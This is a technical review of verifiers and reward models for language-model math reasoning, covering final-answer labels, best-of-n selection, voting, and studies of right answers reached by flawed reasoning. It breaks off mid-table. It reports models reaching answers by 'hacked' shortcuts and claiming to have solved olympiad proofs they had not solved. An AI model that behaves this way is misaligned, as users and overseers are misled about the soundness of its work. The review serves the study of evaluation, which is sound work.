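# Training verifiers to judge the reasoning in language-model answers, not only the final answer

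## Verifiers, final-answer labels and best-of-n selection

A verifier is a model that scores solutions written by a language model. It is mainly used to select one solution from many that the language model, called the generator, writes for the same problem. The verifier scores each candidate, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Researchers developed the method on school mathematics, where every problem has a known numerical answer. The easiest way to train a verifier on such problems is to mark each training solution right or wrong only by its final answer. This labeling doesn't check the reasoning, and critics argue that verifiers trained this way learn to reward bad reasoning whenever it happens to reach the right answer.

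### How a language model writes a solution, and why samples differ

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the problem and everything written so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model produces a step-by-step solution in the same way, writing the intermediate steps before the answer so that the answer can depend on them.

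*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) uses a problem about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. The task is to work out how much she makes per day. A good solution shows that 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs are left and that 9 × 2 = 18, then gives 18 as the answer. The closing number is the final answer, the text before it is the rationale, and the two together are the solution. Writing out the rationale helps a great deal. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), a six-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when it was trained to give the answer directly, without a rationale.

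Two samples from the same model differ because the software usually picks tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the model gives essentially the same solution every time. At higher temperatures it picks less probable tokens more often, and one different token near the start can change the rest of the solution. In one sample the model subtracts all seven eggs, and in another it leaves out the muffins. The models of 2021 also had no mechanism for correcting their own mistakes, as OpenAI explained when it announced the verifier work, so a solution that went wrong tended to stay wrong.

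Drawing many samples gets around the problem if something can then pick out a good one. During training, a simple program can do this by comparing each final answer with an answer key. New questions have no answer key, and Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) give this as a main reason for training a model to score the samples in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*.

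### The 2021 design

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern that most later work follows. They built GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve, and kept 1,000 of them for testing.

1. Fine-tune a GPT-3 model on the training problems and their human-written solutions, for two passes through the data. This model is the generator. With more passes its samples become too alike to be worth choosing between.
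2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem. Label a solution 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 if it does not.
3. Train a separate model, the verifier, for one pass over the labelled solutions. The verifier is also a language model, with a small extra output that gives, after every token, the probability that the solution is correct.
4. For each test problem, sample 100 solutions and return the one that the verifier scores highest.

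Write $y_i$ for the label of solution $i$, $p_i$ for the verifier's score and $N$ for the number of training solutions. The usual training loss is binary cross-entropy, which Kawabata and Sugawara (2024), in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, write as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\right].$$

For any one solution, only one of the two terms is nonzero. If the final answer is right, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30, whether the reasoning is good or bad. Cobbe and colleagues used mean squared error by default, the average of $(p_i - y_i)^2$, and reported that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference. The choice hardly matters here because both losses are lowest when a solution's score equals the share of solutions like it whose final answer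 is right. The verifier is therefore trained to predict the probability of a right final answer, and the quality of the reasoning affects the score only so far as it helps to predict that.

The selection rule, for candidates $s_1, \dots, s_n$ to a question $q$ and a verifier $M_v$, is

$$s^{*} = \arg\max_{s_i} M_v(s_i \mid q).$$

Best-of-n selection with a verifier gave a large gain in 2021. A six-billion-parameter generator paired with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once, an improvement roughly equivalent to a thirtyfold increase in model size. For the 175-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues list GSM8K accuracy of 35% with fine-tuning alone and 55% with a verifier. A small sample of children aged nine to twelve scored 60% on problems from the same set. The verifier brought no benefit when the training set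 was small.

Those scores are now out of date, but the training method is still in use. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) lists GSM8K as saturated, with frontier models above 90%. *TRACE* (2026) describes a selector for the work of AI search agents that learns from answer-level labels with a weighted cross-entropy loss plus two ranking terms. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes conventional practice as largely dominated by models that judge only final answers.

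### Voting, weighted voting and pass@n

A system can also choose without any verifier. Majority voting, which Wang and colleagues introduced under the name self-consistency, discards the rationales and keeps the most common final answer:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where $a_i$ is the final answer of candidate $i$ and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the two match. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) gives the intuition for why this works: there are many ways to get a question wrong and very few ways to get it right, so wrong answers scatter. The method fails when the generator has a favourite mistake.

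Verifier-weighted voting counts each candidate's vote in proportion to its score, so the sum above becomes $\sum_i \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)\, p_i$. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) use this vote to choose an answer, then return the highest-scoring solution that reaches it.

Five invented candidates for the duck problem show how the rules can part company.

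| Candidate | Rationale | Final answer | Verifier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 − 3 = 13 eggs; 13 × 2 = 26 (forgets the muffins) | 26 | 0.30 |
| B | Forgets the muffins, in other words | 26 | 0.25 |
| C | Forgets the muffins, in other words | 26 | 0.20 |
| D | 3 + 4 = 7 eggs used; 16 − 7 = 9; 9 × 2 = 18 | 18 | 0.60 |
| E | 3 + 4 = 7 eggs used; 16 − 7 = 8; 8 × 2 = 18 (two slips that cancel) | 18 | 0.70 |

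Majority voting returns 26, by three votes to two. Best-of-n returns E. Weighted voting also returns E, because 18 has a total score of 1.30 against 0.75 for 26. If the verifier had mistakenly scored A at 0.75, best-of-n would return 26, while weighted voting would still return 18, by 1.30 to 1.20. No rule selects candidate D, the only one with sound reasoning.

Pass@n is a measure rather than a method of choosing. It counts a problem as solved if any of n samples is right, and so gives the accuracy that a perfect selector would reach. Given $m$ samples of which $c$ are right, the standard estimate for one problem, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), is

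$$\text{pass@}n = 1 - \binom{m-c}{n} \Big/ \binom{m}{n},$$

the chance that n samples drawn from the m include at least one right one. For the five candidates above, pass@1 is 0.4, pass@2 is 0.7 and pass@5 is 1. In mathematics "right" here means a matching final answer, so E counts in full.

Selection usually falls far short of this ceiling. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the harder MATH benchmark. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, pass@n, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the largest improvement from voting or a reward model was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Their reward model was off-the-shelf rather than a verifier trained on these problems, so the gap may not be the same size with the design of Cobbe and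 colleagues.

How the selection rules compare depends on the generator and on the scorer. Li, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, tested all three on GSM8K with 100 samples per problem:

| Generator | Majority voting | Best-of-n | Weighted voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 21.3% | 27.0% | 30.6% |
| text-davinci-002 | 61.3% | 62.7% | 68.9% |
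| code-davinci-002 | 80.0% | 65.9% | 82.3% |

With the strongest generator, the verifier alone did much worse than a plain vote. Weighted voting did best each time, and newer work on search agents supports this. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) scores each run by how well the retrieved evidence supports it. With eight runs, majority voting gave 67.3%, taking the top-scoring run gave 69.3% and weighted voting gave 74.0%, against a ceiling of 86.7%. The paper's explanation is that best-of-n relies on one run, whereas a vote averages out some of the scorer's errors. However, Uesato and colleagues put the advantage of weighted voting at about one percentage point, and Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, saw no noticeable gain from adding votes to their best verifier. Voting also needs final answers that a program can match against each other. Proofs have no such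 answers, but best-of-n can still be used for them.

### Which solutions the label misfiles

Candidates D and E both get the label 1, although only one is sound. Classifying solutions by whether the final answer is correct and whether the reasoning is sound gives four kinds.

| | Sound reasoning | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right final answer** | Label 1, as it should be | Label 1: misfiled (a false positive) |
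| **Wrong final answer** | Label 0: nearly empty, because sound steps lead to the right answer | Label 0, as it should be |

The solutions in the top right cell are the problem. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged this problem when they first described the method, and Lightman and colleagues write that such solutions "will be misgraded". Solutions fall in the bottom left cell only when something else has gone wrong, such as a mistake in the answer key. Brown and colleagues found a GSM8K problem whose official answer is incorrect, and Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of their problems contain breaking errors.

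Whether a label is a mistake depends on the reward the designer intends, as *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out. Candidate E's label of 1 is accurate if the designer wants correct final answers, but it is a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning.

An answer-trained verifier, or outcome reward model (ORM), learns from one final-answer label per solution. The 2021 verifier is the standard example. A step-trained verifier, or process reward model (PRM), learns from a separate label on each reasoning step, supplied by human graders or an automatic substitute. Lightman and colleagues rank whole solutions by multiplying the step scores to estimate the probability that every step is correct.

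### The argument against final-answer labels

Kawabata and Sugawara argue that labelling rationales by their final answer makes a verifier worse at distinguishing sound rationales from flawed ones. The full argument against these labels needs four premises.

1. Many right answers rest on flawed reasoning. Where few do, the final-answer label is nearly as good as a label for the reasoning, and the objection has little to work on. Estimates run from under a tenth of right answers, in a sample of GSM8K solutions that Brown and colleagues graded by hand, to about four-fifths on the yes/no questions that Kawabata and Sugawara used.

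2. A verifier trained on such answers does not learn to tell the difference. This needs evidence of its own, because a label that ignores reasoning need not produce a verifier that ignores it. Sound reasoning ends in a right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, so a verifier can lower its loss by picking up signs of soundness, and Uesato and colleagues found early signs that theirs did.

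3. Selection passes the error on or enlarges it. Best-of-n returns the most extreme score in the pile. A verifier can be accurate on average and still lose to the few solutions that it badly overrates, and a larger pile contains more of them; Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy start to fall beyond 400 candidates.

4. This matters even when the final answer is right. Someone who wants only Janet's daily takings loses nothing when the system returns candidate E, but a pupil who wants to learn the method does. Uesato and colleagues add that solutions with wrong answers are easy to filter out, while right answers with wrong steps are much harder to catch. The usual test of a verifier cannot register the harm either, since it grades the selected solution by its final answer.

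## Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

The argument against final-answer labels assumes that many right answers rest on flawed reasoning. Published figures for the share of right answers with flawed reasoning range from under 5% to over 90%. The studies use different models and problems, and they also define flawed reasoning differently, so the term has to be defined first.

### Kinds of false positive

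One small problem shows several ways in which a solution can be a false positive, with a right final answer and flawed reasoning. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, give this example of a task: find the largest constant $C$ for which $a + b \geq C\sqrt{ab}$ holds for all positive $a$ and $b$. The answer is 2. The proof takes one line, since $(\sqrt{a} - \sqrt{b})^2 \geq 0$ rearranges to $a + b \geq 2\sqrt{ab}$, and the two sides are equal when $a = b$. At least four flawed solutions also end in 2:

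- A guess. The solution tries a few pairs of numbers, finds that $(a+b)/\sqrt{ab}$ never drops below 2, and reports 2.
- Cancelling errors. The solution expands the square as $a + b - \sqrt{ab}$, losing a factor of 2, and a second slip puts the factor back.
- An unjustified leap. The solution points out that $a$ and $b$ play the same role, and concludes that the ratio must be smallest when they are equal. It is smallest there, but symmetry alone does not prove it.
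- A misused theorem. The solution cites the theorem that a continuous function on a closed, bounded interval has a minimum, and takes the one point with zero derivative to be that minimum. The positive numbers are not a closed, bounded interval, so the theorem does not apply.

Reasoning models skip steps or generalise from examples more often than they miscalculate. Sheng and colleagues used model judges to check solutions from 29 language models. On average, 85.0% of the solutions had a logical gap and 59.7% generalised from a few cases, while only 6.8% had a miscalculation. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when experts graded models' proofs for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Flawed logic was the most common first error, and the algebra was generally good. Models often checked small cases and then asserted that the pattern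 held for every case.

### Sound, faithful and readable reasoning

Reasoning is sound if its steps are true and each follows from what came before, and it is faithful if the text reflects what the model computed to reach its answer. Anyone who knows the mathematics can check soundness from the text alone, but checking faithfulness requires more than the text. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* that written reasoning need not be faithful.

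Reasoning can be sound but unfaithful, or faithful but unsound. A model that has memorised an answer may write a correct derivation for it afterwards, which is sound but unfaithful. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the opposite case: one model wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing a candidate answer and checking it. That may well be an honest account of a guess, but it doesn't derive the answer. A verifier reads only the text, so it can judge at most whether the reasoning is sound. The literature does not always distinguish the two terms. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) quotes an earlier study that found a gap of about 16 percentage points between right answers and right reasoning and described it as a gap in faithfulness.

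A clear proof can easily be wrong. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) sensibly filters out incorrect proofs before ranking models by the quality of the rest. When Petrov and colleagues used the model o3-mini as a grader, it gave its highest score, 23.8 points out of 42, to QwQ, which experts had given 1.2. Petrov and colleagues suspect that QwQ's simpler write-ups were easier for the grader to interpret.

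### Borderline solutions

The definition is harder to apply to the long solutions of reasoning models, which try ideas, drop them, correct themselves and skip steps. Yeadon and colleagues had to decide how to treat such cases before marking the first error in each of 237 physics solutions. They defined it as the earliest numbered step that commits to a false claim about the physics, the problem or the solution's own earlier steps.

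Under this rule, an abandoned attempt does not count as an error if everything in it is true. For example, a solution can apply conservation of energy correctly, find that it does not help, and move on. If the solution applies conservation of energy incorrectly, that is an error even if nothing later depends on it. Annotators in the pilot disagreed more about this kind of exploratory reasoning than about anything else.

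The same rule also counts a slip as an error when the solution later corrects it, which seems harsh. Suppose a solution to the duck problem gives 16 − 7 = 8, then corrects the 8 to 9, and finishes with 9 × 2 = 18. The answer does not rest on the slip. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) proposes finer labels that fit such cases better, with "error propagation" for steps that build on a flawed premise and "error cessation" for the point where the solution recovers. A corrected step should not count when judging whether a right answer rests on bad reasoning. Petrov and colleagues avoided much of the difficulty by removing the models' thinking traces and grading only the finished write-ups.

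The studies differ most in how they treat omitted steps. Yeadon and colleagues do not mark a plausible claim as false just because its proof is missing. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) requires a solution to have no logical gaps. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) takes a middle course, with guidelines on how much a correct proof may leave out. The symmetry argument above would fail under Guo and colleagues' rule but might well pass under Yeadon and colleagues' rule, because its conclusion is true. The same set of solutions can therefore have a low count of flawed solutions under a lenient rule and a high count under a strict one.

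### Counts before reasoning models

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, the 2022 paper that introduced Google's Minerva models, gave one of the first counts of false positives, which are right answers reached by wrong reasoning. The researchers read the 62-billion-parameter model's solutions to 100 random questions from the MATH benchmark, 20 at each of five difficulty levels. They estimated that about 8% of the model's right answers were false positives. The rate was under 5% at the easiest level and 30% at the hardest, but the 30% comes from only a handful of solutions because the model got many of the 20 hardest questions wrong.

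The same researchers also examined problems where the majority vote over 256 samples was wrong and only one sample had the right answer. About 30% of those right answers were false positives. A good verifier could beat majority voting on these problems, so final-answer labels are least reliable where a verifier could help most.

*ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark that asks for the first wrong step in a maths solution, gives larger samples. It reports these shares of right-answer solutions with at least one wrong step:

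| Benchmark | Right-answer solutions | With a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH (harder school mathematics) | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | 500 | 51.8% |

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) checked this on a single generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. They generated eight solutions to each question in the same four benchmarks, then hand-annotated a random selection of those with right answers. A substantial share contained reasoning errors, and the share was larger on harder benchmarks. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports a share of 26.28% for a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with Claude as the judge.

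The premise is therefore weak for GSM8K, the benchmark on which the method began. Labels based only on the final answer misjudge the reasoning behind one right answer in thirty there, which does little harm, but they misjudge a third to a half of right answers to olympiad problems.

### Yes/no questions and the coin toss

The highest early count of right answers with invalid reasoning comes from much easier questions. Kawabata and Sugawara had Llama-2 7B, a small open model, answer yes/no questions from StrategyQA that require combining several facts. GPT-4, given the relevant facts, then judged whether each rationale was factually and logically consistent. The model answered 59% of the questions correctly, but only 19% of those correct answers had valid reasoning. On 100 rationales that the two researchers also judged, their agreement with GPT-4 had a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is agreement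 no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the 19% could be off by a fair margin.

Only 19% of the right answers come with valid reasoning because the questions are yes/no, so the model can often be right by chance. Of every 1,000 solutions, 590 have the right answer, and about 112 of these have valid reasoning while 478 do not. If valid reasoning always leads to the right answer, 888 solutions lack valid reasoning, and 478 of them (54%) are still right. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the model's invalid reasoning was almost no help in finding the answer.

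The same sum works for any set of problems. Let $s$ be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, and $g$ the share of the other solutions that reach the right answer anyway. The false-positive share of right answers is

$$\frac{(1-s)\,g}{s + (1-s)\,g}.$$

For StrategyQA, $s$ = 0.112 and $g$ = 0.54, which gives 81%. The table shows the result for other values. There, $g$ is set to pure chance for the first two formats and to an illustrative 2% for open answers.

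| Share of solutions with sound reasoning | Yes/no ($g$ = 50%) | Four options ($g$ = 25%) | Open numerical answer ($g$ = 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 6% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 33% | 20% | 2% |
| 10% | 82% | 69% | 15% |

False positives are more common when a problem is harder, which lowers $s$, or when there are fewer possible answers, which raises $g$. Results from Ren and colleagues fit this pattern. They found shortcuts in 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a physics benchmark, and in 42% on the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard questions, even though PHYBench is among the hardest benchmarks they used. They tentatively suggest that whole numbers are easier to search for than formulas.

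But luck does not explain every right answer reached by wrong reasoning. Guo and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models trained with rewards for right final answers. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience graded the reasoning behind 146 competition problems that have a final answer. The models got 117 final answers right, or 80.1%, but only 58 of those solutions had sound reasoning. That leaves 88 unsound solutions, of which 59 reached the right answer, so $g$ is 67%. This is higher than on StrategyQA, even though blind guessing would almost never work on these problems. The models probably found answers by an informed route, such as spotting a pattern in small cases, and then failed to prove them. The strict rule on gaps must also have put some nearly complete arguments among the 88.

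### Expert grading of reasoning models in 2025

By early 2025, reasoning models matched top human contestants in competitions graded only on a numerical answer, but the USAMO requires proofs. Petrov and colleagues had eleven models attempt each of its six problems four times, and two experts graded every solution out of seven points. The best model, an updated DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the eleven scored below 5%. The models nearly always claimed to have solved the problem.

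This result shows that high final-answer scores did not carry over to proofs, but it does not give a false-positive rate. USAMO problems are harder than the numerical ones and also have stricter requirements, so scores would have dropped somewhat even without those requirements. Dekoninck and colleagues removed the difference in difficulty by using the same problems for both measures. They took problems from MathArena, a set of recent competitions with final answers, kept only solutions with the right answer, and had former olympiad contestants grade the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8% of its final-answer accuracy when the proof also had to be correct. OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%, although the two models had similar final-answer accuracy.

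When two judges graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. If they err independently, each is wrong about 5% of the time, which is uncomfortably close to the 8% for Gemini. But most disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error, so the true losses are more likely to be above the measured ones than below them.

The gaps between correct answers and sound reasoning were widest on inequality problems. Sheng and colleagues wrote 200 new problems with the help of olympiad medallists. The final answer to each was a constant or a relation sign. A solution passed only if a model judge accepted the answer and four further judges found no generalising from examples, logical gaps, improper approximations or miscalculations.

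| Model | Right answer | Right answer and sound steps | Right answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 8% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 13% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 24% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 57% |

The judges matched human labels well on 80 development examples, except the miscalculation judge, which agreed with them only 71% of the time. Because a solution must pass every judge, any false alarms would add up and make the survival rates too low, but the error would have to be very large to change the conclusion about Grok 3 mini. The ranking of models is less certain. Here o3 has the soundest reasoning of the four, while Dekoninck and colleagues found it clearly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. A false-positive rate depends on the model, the problems and the grading rule, so applying a rate from one study to another is risky.

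### The gap in 2026

The best models have improved very quickly on contest proofs. In *MathArena* (2025), models scored below 40% on the proofs of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4 scored 95.24% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.4%. A jury of three models graded the proofs, and Enterprise DNA (2026) reported the scores from MathArena's results. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* found that the gap between answers and reasoning shrinks for the best and largest models, whereas earlier work had found that it grew with model size.

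A model that can write a proof on request may still reason less carefully when asked only for an answer. Yeadon and colleagues collected solutions to 79 physics questions from HLE by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step. Of the 107 solutions with a false step, 24 (22%) reached the right answer, a far lower share than among the unsound solutions studied by Guo and colleagues. The count of 24 is somewhat uncertain. Physicists labelled about three-quarters of the solutions and two language models debated all of them, but the two methods agreed on whether there was an error in only 79.3% of cases. The lead author settled 16 of the 24 labels.

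Ren and colleagues measured shortcuts instead of false steps. They count a right answer as "hacked" if the solution replaces the essential step with a search, a guess or a recalled formula. On 3,528 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the hacked share of right answers was 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 21.0% for GPT-5.5, 23.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 44.1% for the much older GPT-4.1.

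The rates that Ren and colleagues report are not quite false-positive rates, because they can include sound solutions. In one of their examples, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated the size of the primes, tested nearby numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. The paper classes this as a hack, but a number has only one prime factorisation, so a matching product proves the answer. The solution avoids the number theory that the problem was supposed to test, but its reasoning is sound, and a verifier that judges soundness would be right to reward it.

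The claim that the figures are lower bounds is also questionable. The model judges that produced them missed 39% of the hacks that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of clean solutions. Misses outnumbered false alarms by 40 to 32, but the sample was chosen to contain plenty of hacks. If only 10% of solutions were hacked, judges with the same error rates would flag about 21% of all solutions. The judges flagged just 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, so their false-alarm rate cannot be 17% everywhere, but the figures for the strongest models could be either too high or too low.

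Ren and colleagues' experiment with prompts is stronger evidence that models often reach right answers without properly deriving them. They told three models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to say that they could not solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest prompt, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the time. The share of answers that were both right and properly derived fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. If the models could have derived the answers they had reached by shortcut, that share should have risen.

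Final-answer labels on such hard questions can also mark sound reasoning as wrong. This is rare on school problems because their answer keys are mostly correct. But Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 HLE physics questions and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or unphysical. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audits six physics benchmarks, finds flaws in all of them, and reports many cases where the model's solution was correct and the reference solution was wrong. A verifier trained on such labels would learn to mark down sound reasoning, and a check for false positives would not reveal the problem because it covers only solutions whose answers match the key.

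## What a verifier learns from final-answer labels

In theory, a perfect verifier trained on final-answer labels would score sound reasoning no higher than flawed reasoning that reaches the same answer. Real verifiers can score sound reasoning higher, but how much higher varies with the problems. They are surprisingly good at picking out the sound solution on school arithmetic, but poor at it on yes/no questions.

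### The ideal answer-trained verifier

Take a solution together with all the others that a verifier cannot tell apart from it, and let $r$ be the share of the group whose final answer is right. The verifier has to give the whole group the same score $p$. Its average cross-entropy loss on the group, and the slope of that loss, are

$$\ell(p) = -\left[\,r\log p + (1-r)\log(1-p)\,\right], \qquad \ell'(p) = \frac{p-r}{p(1-p)}.$$

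The slope is negative when $p$ is below $r$ and positive when it is above, so the loss is lowest at $p = r$. Squared error has the slope $2(p-r)$ and is also lowest at $p = r$.

The score then depends on which solutions the verifier can tell apart. An ideal verifier works out the correct answer from the question and compares it with the answer in the solution. Each of its groups contains only right answers or only wrong ones, so $r$, and therefore the score, is always 1 or 0. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal reward in the same way, as the probability that the response is correct.

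In the duck problem, candidate D (sound) and candidate E (two slips that cancel) both end in 18, so the ideal verifier gives both a score of 1. Best-of-n selection can then return either. Lowering E's score to 0.6 for its slips would raise the loss on E from 0 to 0.51. Training therefore discourages a verifier that can work out the answer from preferring the sound solution.

A verifier that gives a score after every step, however, has to predict an answer that the generator has not yet written, so $r$ is then the chance that the generator will reach the correct answer from that point. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) derives this result for squared error. Even an ideal verifier lowers its score after a wrong step if the generator seldom recovers from such steps. But the score can rise again once the correct answer appears, and Lightman and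 colleagues use the score after the last token when they rank solutions with their answer-trained verifier.

A final-answer label doesn't show whether every step was sound. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treats each step as a possible move between a good and a bad state, and sums the probabilities of all the paths that could have led to the observed result. A right answer fits both a path that was good throughout and one that recovered from an error. It is evidence for whichever state was more likely to produce it, so the label is informative about the reasoning only where flawed reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer.

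### Why a real verifier may still prefer sound reasoning

Most answer-trained verifiers fall far short of this ideal because they output a score without writing anything first. Small models solve few GSM8K problems without a written rationale, so these verifiers can rarely work out the answer themselves and have to predict the label from signs in the text.

Suppose a verifier cannot solve the duck problem but can detect that 16 − 7 = 8 is wrong. Suppose also that 10% of solutions with a detectable error reach the right answer, compared with 90% of the others. The verifier then minimizes its loss by scoring E at 0.1 and D at 0.9. It scores the sound solution higher only because it cannot check the answer directly.

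This by-product weakens when flawed reasoning often reaches the right answer, because a visible flaw then does little to help the verifier predict the label. It should also fade as verifiers get better at solving the problems themselves.

### The experiment on yes/no questions

Kawabata and Sugawara tested directly whether the quality of the reasoning in the training data matters. Their main dataset, StrategyQA, includes questions such as whether US Supreme Court justices serve longer terms than most senators. In one sampled solution, the answer is yes because justices serve for life and senators for six years. Another reaches the same answer from the false statements that justices serve for nine months and that nine months is longer than six years.

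They trained three verifiers from Llama-2 7B, the same model that wrote the solutions. The training sets were of equal size, and solutions with wrong answers served as the negative examples in each. Only the positive examples differed:

- Low quality: solutions with wrong answers, in which the researchers had replaced the final answer with the correct one.
- Baseline: solutions with the right final answer, whatever the reasoning (valid in only about 19% of such solutions).
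- High quality: solutions with the right final answer and reasoning that GPT-4 had judged valid. GPT-4 checked up to 20 solutions per question, and the researchers dropped a question if none passed. This left 1,318 examples.

For each test question, the verifier chose among five candidates. One had valid reasoning and the right answer, two had flawed reasoning and the right answer, and two had a wrong answer. Rationale accuracy is how often it chose the candidate with valid reasoning and the right answer, and answer accuracy is how often it chose any of the three with the right answer. Random choice would give 20% rationale accuracy and 60% answer accuracy.

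The high-quality verifier had significantly better rationale accuracy than the baseline, and the low-quality verifier was close to chance. However, the low-quality result is weak evidence about ordinary training, because most of that verifier's positive examples probably had rationales that contradicted their answers. When the answer to a yes/no question is replaced, the rationale still supports the opposite answer.

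Kawabata and Sugawara replaced the baseline training examples with high-quality ones, 10% at a time. As the share of high-quality examples grew, rationale accuracy rose while answer accuracy stayed largely the same. The better data helped the verifier choose correct answers that also had sound rationales. A test of final answers alone would have missed this improvement.

In a further experiment with the same five-candidate design, the answer-trained baseline verifiers had a rationale accuracy of 30.1% on StrategyQA, 38.9% on ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and 36.0% on DROP (reading comprehension with some arithmetic). All three are well above the 20% expected from random choice, so the verifiers did learn something. But a verifier that recognised every right answer and ignored the reasoning would choose at random among the three candidates with the right answer and score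 33%, so these figures alone are weak evidence of a preference for sound reasoning.

### Did the verifier learn to please GPT-4?

GPT-4 chose the positive examples for the high-quality training set and decided which test candidates counted as valid. The verifier may therefore have learned GPT-4's preferences in wording or detail instead of how to recognise sound reasoning. GPT-4 did not always agree with the two researchers, so its judgments could reflect such preferences.

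A manual check makes this less worrying. Kawabata and Sugawara read 100 rationales that GPT-4 had rejected from each dataset, and found errors in all but 3 from StrategyQA, 7 from ARC-Challenge and 10 from DROP. So most of the candidates counted as flawed were flawed, although this doesn't show that the accepted ones were sound.

In the other result, Llama-2 itself, rather than GPT-4, picked the positive training examples by comparing rationales in pairs, and rationale accuracy on StrategyQA still rose, from 30.1% to 39.0%. GPT-4 still graded that test, but the researchers also compared the two verifiers' choices by hand on 100 StrategyQA pairs and preferred the new verifier's choice in 61% of them. GPT-4's biases may well have inflated the first result, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

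### The experiment on school arithmetic

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had found nearly the opposite on GSM8K two years earlier. They built several generators from a language model with 70 billion parameters. They trained some by imitation, which means fine-tuning on the human-written solutions in GSM8K, and gave others only five worked examples in the prompt. They then improved some of the generators by reinforcement, which meant repeatedly sampling solutions, selecting the best by either final-answer correctness or a verifier's score, and fine-tuning the generator on those.

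The generator produced 96 solutions for each test problem. Without a verifier, the researchers took a majority vote on the final answer and returned a random solution that reached it. With a verifier, they weighted the votes by its scores and returned the highest-scoring solution that reached the winning answer.

The answer-trained verifiers learned to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would match the known one. The step-trained verifier learned from human labels. Annotators saw the problem, the reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, if there was one. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or had to be undone for the solution to succeed. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed the qualifying test, and the researchers later discarded the work of four annotators. This left labels for 9,856 steps in 1,560 solutions.

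Two annotators also rated each of about 200 solutions per system. Trace error is, among solutions with a right final answer, the share that contain at least one wrong step. This is the false-positive rate among the solutions the system returned. In the table, the lower end of each range counts an error only if both annotators saw one, and the upper end counts it if either did.

| Generator | Selection | Trace error (range) | Final-answer error |
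|---|---|---|---|
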